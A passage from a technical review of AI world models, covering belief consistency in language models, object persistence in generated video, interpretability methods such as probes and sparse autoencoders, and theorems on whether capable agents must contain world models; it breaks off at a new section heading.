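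A separate question is whether a model's decisions match its stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. In one conversation they described a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In another they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same stated probability, knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill. It did help in all 16 combinations of task and model setting, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to a statistical predictor that already used the stated probability reduced its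 squared error by 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

Yamin and colleagues also tested the law of iterated expectation. They withheld one fact about the patient and asked each model for the probability of illness, the probability of each possible value of the missing fact, and the probability of illness given each value. The first probability should equal the average of the last ones, weighted by how likely each value is. The gap between the two was typically much larger than for a simple predictor fitted to the true probabilities, and no model was best on every task. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well here, since sensible decisions can be based on probabilities that don't quite add up.

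Newer models look more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models, from Llama 3.1 (2024) to GPT-5.6 (2026), 16 questions about each of 500 cases. They did this in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has the hidden role, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision for others. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers about a case with a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the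 stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance.

Some of the 16 questions described the same decision in different words. Anyone who maximises expected points would make the same choice whether told to act when the probability exceeds 20%, told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question was about a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra showed almost no such effect.

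These results are compatible with the failures of iterated expectation. A model that halved all its probabilities would still rank every case in the same order, but its probabilities for "ill" and "not ill" would add up to 1/2. The success of a single hidden number is therefore good evidence that a model's answers have a common source, but much weaker evidence that they satisfy the probability axioms.

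*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) tested the axioms directly. Beliefs collected in separate conversations often broke them: probabilities of alternatives did not add up to 1, a broad event received a lower probability than a narrower one it included, or two descriptions of the same event received different probabilities. Within a single dialogue, the stronger models were mostly coherent, but without step-by-step reasoning they still failed to update their probabilities accurately in response to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the *martingale property*, a version of iterated expectation that extends over time. When the order of the data doesn't matter and a model keeps generating more data for itself, its predictions may change but should stay the same on average. Language models violated this property in experiments from 2024.

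### Persistence in generated worlds

The natural test for systems that generate explorable scenes is to look away, come back and see whether the scene has stayed the same. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back as far as one minute. Google DeepMind released the next version in October 2026. The company's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and says that visual details and object permanence, the continued existence of things out of view, can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. A Chinese launch report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), cites The Verge as saying that scenes stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the trial version of Genie 3.

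Both Genie 4 figures are for whole sessions, so they set only an upper limit on how long an object can stay the same while out of view. Google DeepMind also uses other Gemini models for the reasoning that helps keep a simulation continuous, so part of the coherence comes from outside the scene generator.

A generated scene can be wrong because it has not changed. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a cat that is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed. In 9,600 videos from 23 models, such events tended to resume from where they were when the camera turned away. Failures were more common for objects that should have changed in place than for objects that should have moved. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Wan family of video generators, the score for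 showing the correct state when the camera returned fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters.

In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the output of ten models with 360 reference clips in which a process, such as powder being poured, continues while the camera points elsewhere. One of their scores measured how confidently a detector identified the object after the camera returned. They concluded that no current model reliably remembers objects while they are out of view. Even a high detector score would not show that the object was in the right state, because the detector only tests whether the object is recognisable.

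A generator can also score well by hardly moving the camera. *R2M-Bench* (2026) therefore compares the similarity between a revisited view and the original with the general similarity between frames in the same video. It scores five aspects of a revisit separately, because a generator may preserve the look of a place but change which place it is, or keep the objects but rearrange them. A generator may also produce two views that are each plausible but could not belong to the same world, as with the robot's four corners.

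### Whose beliefs should agree?

One network can serve thousands of conversations and play a different character in each. Smolin and Wilder note that philosophers disagree about whether beliefs, if there are any, belong to the network, to one running conversation or to a persona. The right standard of consistency depends on which of these holds the beliefs.

A belief state is specific to a conversation, so conversations that contain different evidence should lead to different beliefs. Suppose two copies of the same network control agents in separate corridors. If both agents read "wall" and move right, and only one of them then reads "open", the copies should place their agents in different cells. They should still share the rule for turning evidence into beliefs, including the transition function, because that rule is part of the network.

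In language models, chance blurs this division. Smolin and Wilder had DeepSeek V3.2 and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece helped to predict decisions that followed another, but usually not as well as answers that followed the same piece. Some of what predicts a model's behaviour is therefore common to the whole network, and some is specific to a particular conversation. Coherence within a conversation may be enough for a user who relies on only one, but a hospital that runs thousands also needs them to agree with each other, or patients with identical records could receive different treatment.

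A persona's beliefs can be stable and false without making the network inconsistent. A network playing a flat-earth believer should keep the character's opinions steady throughout the conversation. This creates no contradiction as long as its world model represents the flat earth as the character's belief and keeps it separate from the geography. A contradiction could arise if that belief affected the geography the network uses, for example, to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago.

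## What would make a world model interpretable?

A world model is interpretable to the extent that people can read from it the present state and the rules it uses to predict change, and can find the part relevant to a given question without reading the rest. For example, conversation alone cannot show whether a network playing a flat-earth believer keeps the character's opinion separate from the geography it uses, so an engineer would have to look inside the network and find both.

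### State, rules and parts

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes any world model as an encoder, which turns observations into an internal state, and a transition function. Some also produce outputs such as a picture or a predicted reward. People can have good access to the state but almost none to the transition function.

Suppose a model of the corridor displays "cell 3" but computes the next cell with a network of a million weights. Anyone can see where the model puts the agent, but the display doesn't reveal that walls block moves. A person can work around this in the corridor by testing all six combinations of cell and action. A world of 20 yes-or-no facts and five actions has over five million combinations, which is too many for a person to test, so they need to be able to read the rules. Challagundla and colleagues' software makes such tests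 easier. It can run a model forward without new observations, or replay an episode with one internal value changed, but it shows what the rules do only in the cases someone chose to run.

Existing systems have this gap. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes driving models that forecast which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. A person can inspect the forecast as a 3D map but can't inspect the mechanism that produces it. Other systems come close to having readable rules but represent the state too rigidly.

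A model can have a readable state and readable rules and still be useless to someone with a question. For example, every row of a five-million-row table could be in plain English, yet finding all the rows that affect the brakes could take months. Language models have a similar problem. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored facts to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model then wrote as if the tower stood in Rome when prompted about the tower, but didn't mention it when prompted about Rome. Evidently, the model had no single place for its facts about Rome. The essay predicts that more capable systems will pool their knowledge in a consistent format, because a planner needs access to all of it, and that people could then decode the whole model at once. This is a conjecture, and the Eiffel Tower result is evidence against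 it for the models of the time.

### Where a network keeps its concepts

The most convenient network would have one neuron for each concept, like the neuron that tracked mood in Amazon reviews. But the activity of $n$ neurons is also a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and a concept can correspond to any direction in that space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the activity $y$ is a weighted sum of such directions,

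$$y \approx Wz,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each concept is present and each column of $W$ is one concept's direction. Many experiments fit this picture. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, adding or removing the right vector can strengthen, suppress or replace a concept.

If a network represents no more concepts than it has dimensions, and the concepts' directions are independent, a linear probe can recover each concept from the sum of those directions. *Superposition* means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network with five concepts to fit into two dimensions. The network could store all five when each was rarely present, but when they were usually present it stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other.

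For example, five concepts can be represented by five arrows of length 1 drawn from the same point, 72° apart and numbered around the circle. If only concept 1 is present, the readings along the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and a threshold removes the two false readings of 0.31. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, the sum of their arrows points exactly along arrow 2, with length 0.62, even though concept 2 is absent.

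If each concept is either on or off and at most two are on, all 16 combinations still give different points, so a lookup table could decode them. But a linear probe could not always detect whether concept 2 is on. Concepts 2 and 4 together give a point 0.62 along arrow 3, and concepts 2 and 5 give one 0.62 along arrow 1. Those two points and the tip of arrow 2 form a triangle with concept 2 on at every corner. The point for concepts 1 and 3, where concept 2 is off, lies inside the triangle, so no straight line can separate it from all three corners.

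*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers routinely confuse storing concepts linearly with being able to recover them linearly. A network may do the first even when the second is impossible. The paper also explains why a probe can look perfect in testing. Suppose its training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe that reports concept 2 whenever the reading along arrow 2 exceeds 0.5 will be right every time on such data, but wrong when concepts 1 and 3 appear together.

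### Sparse dictionaries

A researcher who suspects superposition can try to recover both the directions and the concepts present in each input. The usual assumption is that only a few concepts are present at a time. The researcher records the network's activity $y_i$ on many inputs, chooses a number of dictionary entries larger than the number of neurons, and looks for a dictionary $W$ and a short list of active entries $h_i$ for each input that minimise

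$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y_i - W h_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h_i\rVert_1\right).$$

The first term penalises failure to reproduce the activity, the second penalises the total strength of the entries used, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The length of each column is limited because otherwise longer columns with smaller strengths would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Classical algorithms alternate between solving for each $h_i$ with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the $h_i$ fixed. Someone then has to work out what each entry stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it and by changing its strength to see how the network responds.

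Solving a separate problem for every input is slow, so a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) trains a small encoder network to produce $h_i$ in a single pass. SAEs have become the standard tool for interpreting language models.

Sparsity does not always pick out the right answer. In the five-arrow example, the penalty is 2 for concepts 1 and 3 but 0.62 for concept 2 at strength 0.62, so the method would report the wrong concept. More dimensions make such coincidences rarer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million possible concepts, 100 of them present at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear probe about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. These figures set unknown constant factors to 1, so they are a better guide to how the two requirements grow than to how many dimensions a real network needs.

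In their experiments on artificial data, they traced SAE failures to the dictionary, the set of directions an SAE learns. When they supplied the true directions and solved for each input separately, they recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. The SAEs' directions were substantially wrong, and solving for each input separately with those directions still gave worse results. Classical dictionary learning did better on small problems but also failed on large ones. Linear probes may be wrong in theory, but only one unsupervised method, solving for each input with a learned dictionary, beat a simple linear probe on the raw activity of the small language model Pythia-70M.

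Convincing labels are not enough to validate any of these methods. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. A dictionary should therefore have to beat one that the same procedure produces from a random network.

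### Are the neurons readable after all?

A dictionary would be unnecessary if individual neurons were interpretable, but for years most researchers thought they weren't. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as *polysemantic*, responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that they could also occur without superposition, because a network might store its concepts at right angles to one another in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

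In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected the explanation he had helped to establish. He now thinks Inception v1's last layers were muddled because of flaws in its design and in the tools researchers used to study it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions learned coarser concepts, using one neuron for many kinds of car, for example, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

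Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata admits that the new figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats this as one job that expanded in an orderly way, but a stricter judge might count two.

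In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (November 2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" for both. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

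Cammarata's colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text seldom resembles what activates the neuron. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied for each word raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. That fits an earlier finding by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do.

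A very large number of neurons still remain. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise. The share of neurons a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, the unit of text a model processes at each step. Even if each of those neurons has a clear label, nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings (cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026).

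The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they examine different things. Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap study individual neurons. Barin-Pacela and colleagues discuss the activity that a probe or SAE reads, which in a language model is often a shared vector of a few thousand numbers. The neurons of every layer add their outputs to that vector, and there are far more neurons than numbers, so the outputs would overlap even if every neuron had exactly one job. If each neuron does have one job, looking at which neurons wrote to the vector may be a better way to find out what a model represents than probing the sum. The neuron results mainly help with reading the state. They help less with finding the relevant part, and a list of neuron jobs does not yet give a rule for how the world changes.

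### Would its concepts match ours?

People could not interpret a model whose concepts meant nothing to them, even with perfect access to those concepts. Two models can make identical predictions with quite different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one person, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable Bob uses.

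Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, such as readings taken at different places. A *natural latent* $\Lambda$ meets two conditions. Under *mediation*, the observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common:

$$P(X_1,X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Under *redundancy*, each observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

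$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from any large enough chunk of the gas. Once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give no information about the details of another.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$ and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which makes it natural. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's latent accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, so it must contain anything that can be computed from each of them alone. It is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's must be computable from either.

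Suppose the agent in the corridor has two identical wall sensors. Alice explains their agreement by whether the agent is at an end, and Bob explains it by the cell number. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice's is also redundant, because either sensor alone reveals whether the agent is at an end. Bob can work out Alice's latent from the cell number, but she cannot recover the cell number from hers.

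If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the theorem guarantees that some human concepts have a translation in the AI's terms. It does not guarantee that all of the AI's concepts have a translation in ours. Even when a translation exists, it may be far too complicated for a probe.

Many situations also have no exact natural latent. For example, if a coin with unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000 flips each, the bias satisfies mediation, but neither batch determines it exactly. The side that comes up more often will usually be the same in both batches, unless the coin is nearly fair, but knowing which side it is leaves out how biased the coin is. Wentworth and Lorell prove approximate versions of their results for such cases, with errors that grow as the conditions hold less closely.

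Experiments suggest that networks converge on similar representations more than they have to. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, even text and images, approach a common representation of the reality behind the data. They mainly tested whether items that are neighbours in one network's representation are also neighbours in another's. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work as evidence of convergence between AI systems. But two networks can both represent a lynx as closer to a cat than to a bus and still divide up animals differently. People also produced most of the text and chose most of the photographs that networks learn from, so some of the similarity may come from human categories already in the data.

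A model that predicts better than people do might need concepts they lack. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that efficient concepts are largely features of the world, so people and the model would arrive at the same ones. The paper argues that a system without reusable concepts would lose useful shortcuts. That is a reason to expect the model to have parts, but not to expect people to recognise them. The theorem gives limited reassurance because it covers only observations on which the two models already agree, and a better model must predict some observations differently.

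People can learn some unfamiliar concepts, as they once learned a precise concept of temperature. But a concept would be uninterpretable if even its shortest accurate description were too long for a person to use, and no result about natural latents rules out such concepts.

### Building in physical meaning

Designers can avoid some of this translation work by fixing in advance what parts of the model should mean. Peper and colleagues propose four principles for models of the physical world. The first is to divide the model's internal state into sections with different purposes. A driving model might have one section for the car's motion, one for interactions with other drivers, and one for other relevant information.

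Their next principle is that the internal state should change when, and only when, the meaning of the observation does. For an encoder $\mathrm{enc}$, a change $f$ to the observation and the matching change $g$ to the state, they require

$$\mathrm{enc}(f(x)) = g(\mathrm{enc}(x)).$$

If a camera films the whole corridor, mirroring the picture should swap cells 1 and 3, but repainting the walls should not change the cell number. An expert has to choose which changes matter, because that depends on the task.

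Peper and colleagues also recommend using every label available, however rough. Exact position labels can train the state directly. If the designers only know that a position $p$ lies within some range, they can penalise values outside it and add a penalty on $\lVert p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}\rVert^2$, which is zero when an object moves at constant velocity. Without labels, the model can still learn from the structure of the data, but the designers can be less sure that a given number in the state represents speed.

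The last principle is to divide the model's output into parts that engineers can verify separately, because checking a safety property across every possible camera image is impractical. Some methods use a generative model that turns states into images, but a proof about the model's latent values guarantees nothing about the road unless someone knows which physical states those values represent. Peper and colleagues tested each principle in small experiments on two benchmarks. The results are some evidence for the individual ideas, but not for a fully readable model of a city street. A more radical option is to write the rules themselves in readable form.

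### The cost of leaving things out

The driving model's section for "whatever else is relevant" has no assigned physical meaning, so the model's predictions may depend on information that nobody can interpret. Removing the section would make the model easier to interpret, but it would also lose anything the designers had failed to name.

Dictionaries involve the same trade-off. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The labelled entries had left out much of the information the model used. Designs that favour readable neurons can have a similar flaw. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* describes one that raised the share of neurons with a quickly recognisable meaning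 from 35% to 60% without hurting performance, but it may have done so by making other features harder to find.

The 2.9% rise in error that Tigges and colleagues report is a far smaller loss, but average error can stay low even when a model fails in the cases that matter most. Omitting a rule that a model needs once in 10,000 predictions hardly changes its average error, even if that rule concerns brake failure. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted to reverse-engineer networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A readable summary that is accurate on ordinary text may still fail to predict such behaviour.

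Designers can at least measure how much a model's predictions depend on the unlabelled part of its state. They can scramble that part and see which predictions change, with separate tests for rare and dangerous situations. If the braking forecast stays the same in all of them, an engineer has some reason to trust an explanation of it that uses only the labelled parts, but if the forecast changes in any of them, that explanation is incomplete.

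## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Some roboticists have tried to do without world models. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Parallel units in each robot's control system connected sensing directly to action, without a shared model of the office. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model". A robot can sense where a wall is when it needs to, instead of remembering the location.

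Conant and Ashby had argued the opposite two decades earlier. In their good regulator theorem, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator gives a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. For example, the weather and a thermostat together determine the temperature of a room. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, by minimising the entropy of $Z$.

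Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state of the system, and these lead to different outcomes. If in that state it always chose the response whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so it isn't the best possible regulator. The best regulators therefore randomise only between responses with the same outcome, and could use just one such response without doing worse. The simplest of these regulators has a fixed response to each state, $R = h(S)$, and Conant and Ashby count this mapping as a model of the system.

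The mapping can be trivial. Suppose the regulator's response is a pair of moves in the corridor and the outcome is the agent's final cell. "Right, right" leads to cell 3 from anywhere, so an agent that always makes these moves is a perfect regulator, even if it observes nothing. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees $S$ itself, which removes the need to infer the state from incomplete observations. Predictability is also an odd measure of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would count as a good regulator.

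In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth repaired the result by giving the regulator a memory and several possible tasks. The regulator receives data, decides what to keep, and only then learns which task it faces. Suppose any difference in the probabilities it should assign to the system's states would change the best choice in at least one task. If the regulator performs optimally and keeps as little information as possible, what it keeps must be equivalent to those probabilities. For example, an agent that has read "wall" and may have to bet on its cell at any odds must remember the belief 1/2, 0, 1/2.

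Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, changed the meaning of "model". They proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. They may also be trivial, so the theorem applies even to robots that seem to manage without a model and does not seriously challenge Brooks's view.

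### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming a more capable agent. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules. The agent can see the state and can get from any state to any other. Its simplest goals are to be in a given state or take a given action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of up to $n$ such sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

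The agent is a policy that picks one action for each goal and history, without randomising. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ compares it with the best possible agent. For every goal of up to $n$ sub-goals, it must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best agent succeeds}).$$

An agent with $\delta = 0.2$ has at least 80% of the best achievable chance of success at each goal. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained. They prove that its choices alone determine an approximate transition function, which is a world model in the fuller sense.

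The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the agent can now see its cell number but has unreliable motors, so that a move right from cell 1 succeeds with probability $P$. A researcher asks it to attempt the move ten times and either succeed at most $r$ times or succeed more than $r$ times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, left for "at most $r$" and right for "more than $r$". It can always return to cell 1 for another attempt, so its only real decision is which outcome to choose. If $P = 0.9$, the probabilities are as follows.

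| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | More |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | At most |

A perfect agent switches its choice at $r = 9$, the median number of successes. Someone who has never seen the corridor can conclude from this that $P$ is about 9/10. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could wait until $r = 10$ to switch, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It could not switch at $r = 8$, because 0.26 is less than half of 0.74. Its choices therefore still provide an estimate of $P$, but a less precise one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

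### How accurate the model has to be

For a transition with true probability $P$, Richens and colleagues prove that the extracted estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals can offset a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.99$, which may succeed only 1% as often as the best agent, satisfies the same bound if $n = 10{,}001$.

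For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. When $P = 0.001$, again with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is about 0.0045, over four times $P$, so the extracted model could give the event a probability of zero. The agent may not have learned about the event either, because in a goal that counts occurrences over 100 attempts, the best choices are the same for every $P$ from 0 to about 0.0069. In that range, the event will probably not occur in any of the attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would require goals of about 2,000 sub-goals.

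A perfect agent might have to know more than these counting goals reveal. If the corridor contained a fair coin, a researcher could ask the agent to bring about either the rare event or ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 0.00098. The rare event is very slightly more likely, so a perfect agent would choose it. But a slightly imperfect agent, with $\delta = 0.03$, could choose either, so its choice would not show whether it knows which is more likely.

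Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. The average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the longest goal length at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every length tested, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extraction still recovered the transition function with a low average error. So the method does not seem to require agents that are competent at every goal, at least in an environment this small.

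### Agents that need less

The bound is useless for $n = 1$, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues explains why. If all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, even perfect choices don't narrow down the value of any individual transition probability. To get from cell 1 to cell 2 in one step, the agent only has to know that moving right gives it the best chance. It makes the same choice whether the motors work 90% of the time or 10%.

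Looking further ahead does not by itself require an agent to have a full model. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study an agent that maximises a single reward over many steps. Its environment has $n$ states (here $n$ is not the number of sub-goals) and $m$ actions, and every transition function is equally likely at the start. If the reward differs between at least two states, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

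The proof uses a symmetry between actions. There are $m^n$ policies, each assigning one action to every state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves $1/m^n$ of the possible environments.

With three cells and two actions, that comes to three bits, one for the better action in each cell. Three bits are too few to determine the twelve free numbers in the corridor's transition function. A plain table of the best action in each state also takes $n \log_2 m$ bits, so this information about the environment contains nothing beyond the table. Harwood and colleagues call this an implicit world model, but it is one only in a weak sense, since nobody could use those three bits to predict how often the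 motors fail. A Brooks-style robot with one fixed job could have that much information and still represent nothing about its surroundings except what to do in them.

An agent needs a detailed model when it has to pursue many different goals over several steps. Between the two extremes, an agent may need only part of one. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents able to achieve a range of goals stated in language must have a predictive model of the states and actions that bear on those goals. In their tabletop robotics tasks, searching with a partial model considered fewer options and earned higher rewards than searching with a full one.

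### Chance, hidden states and changing rules

An agent's choices can reveal less about what it has learned if it randomises them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. Above that limit, an agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the two options in every either-or goal. Its choices would then reveal nothing about what it has learned, but it would always have at least half the best possible chance of success.

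Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. A researcher can offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes. If a move works with probability 0.9, a perfect agent would rather attempt 21 successes in a row (probability 0.109) than one failure (0.1), but would prefer the failure to 22 successes (0.098). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.897 and 0.901. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

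The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the true states. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose its first action. After that, it can move at random and will eventually make all the attempts, without ever knowing when it has made one. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent got less credit for succeeding slowly. If the goals concerned only observations, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

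Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this problem by having the agent bet on tests, which are the sequences of actions and observations used in predictive state representations. The agent only has to do well on average, and it may randomise. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. Choosing the wrong side with probability $w$ lowers the agent's chance of success by a fraction $\tfrac{2}{3}w$, so an agent within 5% of the best possible chance chooses the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time.

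An agent needs memory to win such bets. The histories "wall, right, wall" and "wall, left, wall" end with the same reading, but a move left will show "open" only after the first. An agent that wins bets on this test must be in different internal states after the two histories. Kaelbling and colleagues had shown that a belief state is enough to act well. Nayebi's theorems show that something like a belief state is also necessary, but only for distinctions that the bets test.

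Yamin and colleagues prove a related result about rules that the agent isn't told. For example, some corridors might have their controls swapped, so that "left" moves the agent right. An agent going from cell 1 to cell 3 has to pass through cell 2, where the correct action depends on which kind of corridor it is in. If it performs well in both kinds, its memory at cell 2 must differ between them. To show that the full transition function can be reconstructed from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory can be used to predict how well the agent could do at a set of extra goals designed to test single steps.

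Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together when someone presses a button. An agent that only has to switch them on and off can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp triggers the fan. If someone then removes the bulb, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the fan will still come on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

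Even a perfect transition function leaves some causal questions open, such as whether a move left would have failed when a move right did. It would have if the battery was flat, but not necessarily if the fault was in one motor. Both explanations can give the same probability of failure for each action, so, as Nayebi shows, the agent's choices do not generally settle such questions.

### A model in the policy

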